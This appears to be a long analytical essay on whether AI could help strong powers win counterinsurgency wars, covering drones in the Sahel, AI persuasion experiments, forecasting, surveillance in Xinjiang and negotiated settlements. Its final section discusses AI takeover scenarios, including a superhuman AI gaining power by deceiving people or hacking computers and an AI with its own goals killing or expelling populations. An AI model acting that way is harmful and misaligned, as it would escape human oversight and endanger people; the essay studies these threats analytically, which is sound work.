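Lyammouri and Milnes recorded 245 drone incidents involving armed groups in seven West and Central African countries between September 2023 and early July 2026. On 11 March 2026 the Azawad Liberation Front sent about 25 drones in two waves against a camp at Gao airport in Mali. A Russian air defence system stopped most of the first wave but failed against the second. Some groups reportedly steer drones through a long fibre-optic cable instead of by radio, so jamming does not stop them.

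The defenders were often unprepared and used counter-drone weapons in only ten of the 245 incidents. A richer army would be harder to attack. Lyammouri and Milnes think a shortage of drones now limits the groups more than a lack of skill does. One group, the al-Qaeda affiliate JNIM, mostly drops bombs from reusable drones.

There is much less evidence that insurgents use AI. In February 2026 Lyammouri said that armed groups in the Sahel were using AI tools that work offline, according to Al Jazeera's *Are drones, AI making it harder to fight armed groups*. He said the tools could help drones avoid detection and jamming, and that the groups also used them to make training material and propaganda. Meserole expected AI to strengthen insurgents in weak states while giving them less room to operate elsewhere. The Sahel fits the first half of that forecast so far, although drones have played a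 much larger part than AI. Lyammouri and Milnes attribute the conflict to bad government and local grievances, which predate the drones.

### How much better control would add

Suppose a war succeeds only if the army gains military control and the country then reaches a political settlement. The chance of success is the chance of control multiplied by the chance of a settlement once the army has control. The figures below are invented.

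| Case | Military control | Settlement after control | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 90% | 30% | 27% |
| Better control | 99% | 30% | 29.7% |
| Better settlement | 90% | 33% | 29.7% |
| Better control and a better settlement | 99% | 40% | 39.6% |
| Better control but a worse settlement | 99% | 20% | 19.8% |

Raising the chance of control from 90 to 99 percent removes nine-tenths of the military failures but adds only 2.7 percentage points to the chance of success, the same gain as raising the chance of a settlement from 30 to 33 percent.

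The result depends heavily on the initial chance of control. An army can win nearly every battle and still fail to control the countryside, as the Americans did in Afghanistan. If the chance of control were only 40 percent and AI doubled it, the chance of success would also double, from 12 to 24 percent.

A good objection to holding the chance of a settlement at 30 percent while control improves is that the way an army gains control can affect what happens afterwards. If AI let it win with fewer civilian deaths, people might be more willing to accept the government it defended. If AI also made the war cheaper, the foreign power could afford to stay while politicians negotiated. The Marines' better relations with Vietnamese villagers give the objection some support.

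Cheaper force could also make a settlement less likely. Maliki did not use the calm after 2007 to share power, and a client government that expects robots to protect it indefinitely has even less reason to compromise with its rivals. In this example, a drop in the chance of a settlement from 30 percent to just over 27 percent would cancel the whole gain from better control.

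## Whether superhuman AI could remove the political and social causes of failure

Once an army can control a country, its success depends mainly on reaching a political settlement. Superhuman AI might make a settlement more likely by persuading people, advising leaders, running a government or finding a bargain that both sides would keep. It might also let an army rule people without their consent. Most of the evidence comes from weaker AI systems, and much of it from peacetime experiments.

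### Persuasion

In written conversation, AI already changes people's minds more than skilled humans do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, each person rated a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or an AI that argued for it, and then rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of a control group, who chatted with an AI about something non-political.

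The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many returned for a second experiment after practising against the AI that had beaten them.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
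| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it delivers. Its replies averaged 294 words and began within a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When limited to human length and speed, the AI only tied with the coached debaters. In the fourth experiment, where people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

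When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect on donations had disappeared.

Even a small effect could matter in a war, because an army does not need to convert everyone. Suppose 10 of a village's 1,000 adults are willing to report bombs and gunmen. Persuading another 10, only 1 percent of the adults, would double the number of informers. AI could also talk to people as often as they would listen, and repeated conversations might keep the effect from fading.

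But informers risk their lives, whereas participants in the donation experiment risked at most a pound. The Sunni groups in Iraq that turned against al-Qaeda before 2007 needed soldiers nearby more than persuasion.

An occupier also has to persuade people who distrust it. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception with ChatGPT. Warning people beforehand that it was biased against their party reduced persuasion by 28 percent and made them argue back more. In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) told 403 Americans that a chatbot was either American or Chinese. People trusted the supposedly Chinese one less at first, but it changed their minds about as much. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of AI conversations about conspiracy theories, some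 people who were not persuaded said they did not trust the AI, and trust made some difference to the results.

These studies are evidence against the idea that people simply ignore a foreign or distrusted AI, but the participants had volunteered and had no reason to think the chatbot's makers had raided their homes. An occupier's situation is closer to that in the survey by Lyall and colleagues in Afghanistan, which found that harm done by foreign troops reduced support for the coalition.

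People in a war can also compare what they hear with what they see. An AI might convince a farmer that the government will protect him, but he will stop believing it if insurgents come to his house at night. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. An occupier that used these methods would make more false claims, which villagers could discover.

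None of these experiments set one persuasive AI against another. Insurgents could use an open-weight model only months behind the best, and their task may be easier than the government's. *Irregular Warfare, Part Two* (Garcia and Giordano, 2026) argues that an influence campaign often aims only to make people doubt what is true and whom they can trust. A government that wants people's cooperation has to persuade them of much more.

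Insurgents could also use AI to try to turn the stronger country's voters, whose patience matters most in Mack's theory, against the war. The war's domestic opponents could do the same, while the government could use AI to defend the war. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that if both sides have equally good AI, the companies that build it may gain the most influence, because they decide which positions their models will promote.

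### Advice to leaders

Better forecasts could stop a government from starting a hopeless war, or lead it to choose an achievable aim. An AI that had correctly predicted hundreds of political events would be harder to dismiss than a few worried officials. If such an AI had forecast in 2002 that building a lasting Afghan state would take decades and that the Taliban would recover if nobody made peace with them, American leaders might have settled for destroying al-Qaeda's bases. Better forecasting may be the most promising way for AI to prevent political failure, since it does not require anyone in the foreign country to change.

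Brenner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, expects AI to improve short-term political forecasting but not to eliminate strategic surprise, because the necessary data will often be missing or corrupt. The long-term effects of a war are even harder to foresee. Small Wars Journal's *AI Enhanced Risks to Irregular Warfare* (2025) gives the example of France's 2013 intervention in Mali, which began well but contributed to the loss of French influence across the Sahel. Even so, an AI that accurately reported its own uncertainty would have been useful to governments that were far too confident.

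Leaders have often ignored good warnings, as Johnson's advisers did after the SIGMA war games. They may also continue a war they expect to lose. In August 1972 Nixon told Kissinger that South Vietnam would probably never survive anyway, and Kissinger replied that they needed a formula to hold things together for a year or two. They would have learned little from an accurate forecast. A public forecast might have had more influence, because Congress and voters could have used it against them.

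AI advisers could also tell leaders what they want to hear. Marcus worries that senior American defence officials may be susceptible to such flattery. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had made the model too agreeable. Developers can train a model to disagree with its users, but a leader who dislikes its answer can rephrase the question or consult a different model. Brenner also expects governments to keep distorting intelligence for political reasons, as Westmoreland did in Vietnam.

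Forecasts are only one part of a decision. In *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), Goldfarb and Lindsay divide decisions into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, while judgment means deciding how much each possible result is worth. They argue that judgment becomes more valuable as AI makes prediction easier, just as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter. Their *Prediction and Judgment* (2021) concludes that AI will make people more important in war. The US Army War College Press's foreword to Pfaff's *Fighting with Data* (2026) similarly warns against expecting faster computation to replace military judgment.

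In Afghanistan, for example, an AI might have predicted that 2,500 American troops could keep the Taliban out of Kabul for another ten years and estimated how many people would die. Americans would still have had to decide whether keeping the Taliban out was worth those deaths.

Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote about machine learning as a prediction tool, which they distinguished from a general artificial mind. Superhuman AI could take over much of what officers now call judgment, such as choosing between two plans that serve the same aim. It could also show leaders that their aims conflict. But it could not discover how much a country should sacrifice for an ally, because that depends on what the country's people value.

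### Running a government

AI could do much of the routine work that the governments in Saigon and Kabul did badly. It could pay salaries, keep tax records and decide simple land disputes within days, as the Taliban's judges did. Goldfarb and Lindsay consider administration well suited to automation because it has clear goals and plentiful data. But they are thinking of bureaucracies that already work. In much of Afghanistan the official records were missing or false, and a court run by AI would still have needed armed men to enforce its rulings.

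There is good evidence that monitoring can reduce corruption even during a war. Michael Callen and James Long tested this in Afghanistan's 2010 parliamentary election (*Institutional Corruption and Election Fraud*, 2015). They told officials at randomly chosen polling centres that observers would photograph the local vote counts and compare them with the official results. The announcement reduced theft of election materials by about 60 percent and votes for candidates connected to election officials by about 25 percent. AI could check every contract and payroll in this way.

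Officials who lose money to a new system will try to get around it. In a trial that began in 2009, some Afghan police officers received their pay by mobile phone. Many thought they had received a rise, because their commanders had been keeping part of their cash wages. One commander reportedly took his men's phones and tried to collect the money himself.

Exposing corruption also does not ensure that anyone is punished. Karzai freed an aide accused of bribery. Even with complete information about theft, the Americans would have feared that cutting off the government would hand the country to the Taliban.

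AI might give the patron a more believable threat than withdrawal. The patron could threaten to pay soldiers directly or replace a corrupt ministry with software, and could do either without abandoning the war. But a president who could no longer hand out jobs and money might lose the supporters who kept him in power. If he fell or turned against the patron, the patron would have to find another client or govern the country itself.

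People might also see a government run by foreign software as an occupation, however well it worked. But foreigners paid for the village grants that Beath and colleagues studied, and those grants still increased support for the Afghan government in most districts. Villagers chose the projects themselves, which AI administrators could also allow. Good administration would probably help most where people object to how the government behaves rather than to who controls it.

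### Control without consent

A government with enough surveillance might not need people to accept it. In Xinjiang, in western China, many Uyghurs reject Beijing's authority, and militants carried out deadly attacks in 2013 and 2014. The authorities responded with cameras, checkpoints and a computer system that combines personal data and flags people as suspicious. According to police documents published by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists in 2019, the system flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. The police sent 15,683 of them to detention camps that China calls training centres, and detained another 706 as criminal suspects.

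Researchers estimate that China detained a million or more people in Xinjiang. The government says there have been no terrorist attacks there since the end of 2016. Outsiders cannot fully verify this claim, but there is no sign of a sustained insurgency. Xinjiang is therefore strong evidence that a state can suppress armed resistance from people who do not accept its rule.

The Chinese case is weaker evidence about AI, because China also used mass detention and hired tens of thousands of extra police. Governments had already defeated insurgencies through coercion without AI in Malaya and Sri Lanka. China also controlled the territory before it installed the cameras, whereas a foreign army would often have to win control first.

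*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tried to isolate the effect of facial-recognition AI on unrest in China. Chinese police buy more of this AI after unrest, so a simple comparison could make it look as if the AI caused the unrest. The paper therefore used weather that makes protests more likely, which no government can choose, and tested whether such weather led to less unrest where police had already bought more AI.

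An increase of one standard deviation (a common measure of how much places differ) in police AI reduced the number of extra protests that bad weather led to by a quarter. The same increase in both AI and cameras reduced it by half. Cameras alone did not have this effect, and neither did AI bought by other government departments. The police also hired fewer people after buying AI, which suggests that it can replace some police staff.

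The basic estimate for AI alone is only marginally significant, though it is clearer when the researchers account for population. The study measures protests, demands and threats rather than armed attacks. It also leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments, which make up almost 40 percent of police AI contracts in Xinjiang. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's political stability comes mainly from AI.

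Earlier surveillance states depended on people who could refuse to obey. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 employees and well over 150,000 informers in a country of 16 million, but the government collapsed in the autumn of 1989. The protests grew too large to stop without mass shootings, and Soviet troops stayed in their barracks. Robotic police might have fired on the protesters, which is a good reason to think AI could make rule without consent last longer than it has in the past.

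Whether that would count as political victory depends on the aim.

| Aim | Could surveillance and force achieve it? |
|---|---|
| Hold territory | Probably, for as long as the stronger side stays |
| Stop attacks from the territory | Probably, except by groups that can operate elsewhere |
| Leave behind a government that survives alone | Only if that government can run and protect the system |
| Establish a democracy | No, because people who fear punishment cannot choose freely |

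If the United States had wanted only to keep al-Qaeda out of Afghanistan, it might have accepted permanent surveillance as a success. In Iraq, it wanted an elected government that Sunnis would accept, and it planned to leave. Handing such a surveillance system to Maliki would have made it easier for him to arrest his Sunni rivals. An enemy could also capture the system. When the Afghan government collapsed in 2021, the Taliban seized American devices that identify people by fingerprints, irises and faces, according to The Intercept.

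### Finding a bargain and keeping it

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why two sides fight when both would be better off agreeing to the likely result in advance. One of his answers is that each side has private information about its own strength and reasons to exaggerate it. Another is that neither can be sure the other will keep its promises.

AI could help with the first problem. Suppose two sides are fighting over 100 square kilometres, the winner will take all of it, and the war will harm each side as much as losing 10 square kilometres would.

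| What they believe about the stronger side's chance of winning | Least it will accept | Most the weaker side will give up | Possible deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both think 70% | 70 − 10 = 60 | 70 + 10 = 80 | 60 to 80 |
| Stronger side thinks 90%, weaker side thinks 60% | 90 − 10 = 80 | 60 + 10 = 70 | None |

An AI that both sides trusted could bring their estimates closer. But Hamas could not prove how strong its tunnels were without helping Israel find them. The two sides could instead give their secrets to a neutral AI that revealed only the terms of a deal, if each believed the secrets would stay safe.

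AI can also help people find wording they all accept. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues had an AI write joint statements for groups of British people who disagreed about politics. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time. Better wording would have helped less in Gaza, where the dispute was largely about who would act first.

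Barbara Walter reports in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997) that between 1940 and 1990, negotiations settled 55 percent of wars between states but only 20 percent of civil wars. She argues that civil wars are harder to settle because a group has to disarm and then cannot punish its opponent for cheating. Outside powers can help by guaranteeing the agreement.

AI could watch for cheating and divide a deal into many small steps, so that neither side risked much at once. If Hamas gave up 5 percent of its weapons each time Israel withdrew a short distance, a broken promise early on would do little harm to either side. But at some point Hamas would become too weak to resist and would have to trust Israel to complete the withdrawal. Detecting an Israeli violation would not help Hamas unless someone was willing to punish Israel for it.

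Robotic peacekeepers might provide that punishment. The guarantor that owned them would have less reason to leave after an attack than the United States had in Somalia, but the weaker side would still have to believe that the guarantor would use them against a powerful ally.

Bargaining could become harder if the stronger side alone had superhuman AI. Fearon also showed that a side may prefer to fight now if it expects its enemy to grow much stronger and then demand more. Iran's leaders already doubt that the United States would keep an agreement. They would have more reason to doubt it if they expected American AI to make a future attack cheaper and more effective.

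### Does greater intelligence bring power?

Some people think these wars provide little evidence about superhuman AI, because human armies failed through poor decisions and limits on the force they were willing to use. Gerras and Hill make part of this argument in *Meat Versus Machines*. They do not discuss these wars, but they think AI may come to make better decisions than experienced commanders. People develop reliable intuition when their environment is predictable and they get frequent practice and quick feedback, and war seldom provides any of these. Gerras and Hill also cite the psychologist Paul Meehl's finding that simple statistical methods usually matched or beat expert predictions.

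A better planner might have avoided many errors, such as dissolving the Iraqi army and trusting Sherzai's lists of supposed Taliban. But AI would have few wars to learn from. Lindsay (2023) argues in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* that AI succeeds in business because companies have good data, stable rules and many chances to practise. Gerras and Hill reply to this kind of argument that newer systems can learn from very few examples. That is a fair answer about competence, but it does not show that any plan would have made Maliki willing to share power.

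Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, argued in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) that small groups of Europeans conquered large regions even though their advantages in technology, strategy and diplomacy were not overwhelming. A superhuman AI might do the same with a larger advantage.

Lindsay calls Cortés's conquest of Mexico an outlier, because armies usually adapt to new weapons. Cortés also had tens of thousands of Indigenous allies who wanted to defeat the Aztecs, and smallpox killed many of his enemies. Kokotajlo's supporters can reasonably say that winning those allies was itself a use of intelligence. The Americans also found willing allies in Afghanistan in 2001, but their victory did not last. Spain, however, ruled Mexico for 300 years, so conquest by a small force can have lasting political results.

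Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment, and argue that people can limit AI's power even as it becomes more capable. An AI may know how to end a war but lack the money, troops or authority to do it. The usual reply is that a sufficiently intelligent AI could acquire these by earning money, deceiving people or breaking into computers.

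Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' donation experiment is some evidence against the second prediction, because AI was much better than professionals at getting people to donate money. But the sums were tiny, and people may not have seen giving to charity as against their interests. Persuading a soldier to surrender or a president to give up power would be a much harder test.

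The argument about restraint depends on what the stronger side wants. In RAND's study, most governments that used the harshest methods lost, but those governments still needed soldiers, taxpayers and people to govern. An AI with its own goals might eventually need none of these if it controlled enough robots and factories. If it wanted only land or resources, it could kill or expel the population without needing anyone to accept its rule.

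The seven wars are poor evidence about an actor like that. They are more relevant to governments using AI to pursue their usual aims, such as a friendly regime or a neighbour that keeps its promises. They may also be relevant to the early stages of a conflict with a hostile AI, when the AI would still need people to supply its electricity, make its chips and repair its machines.
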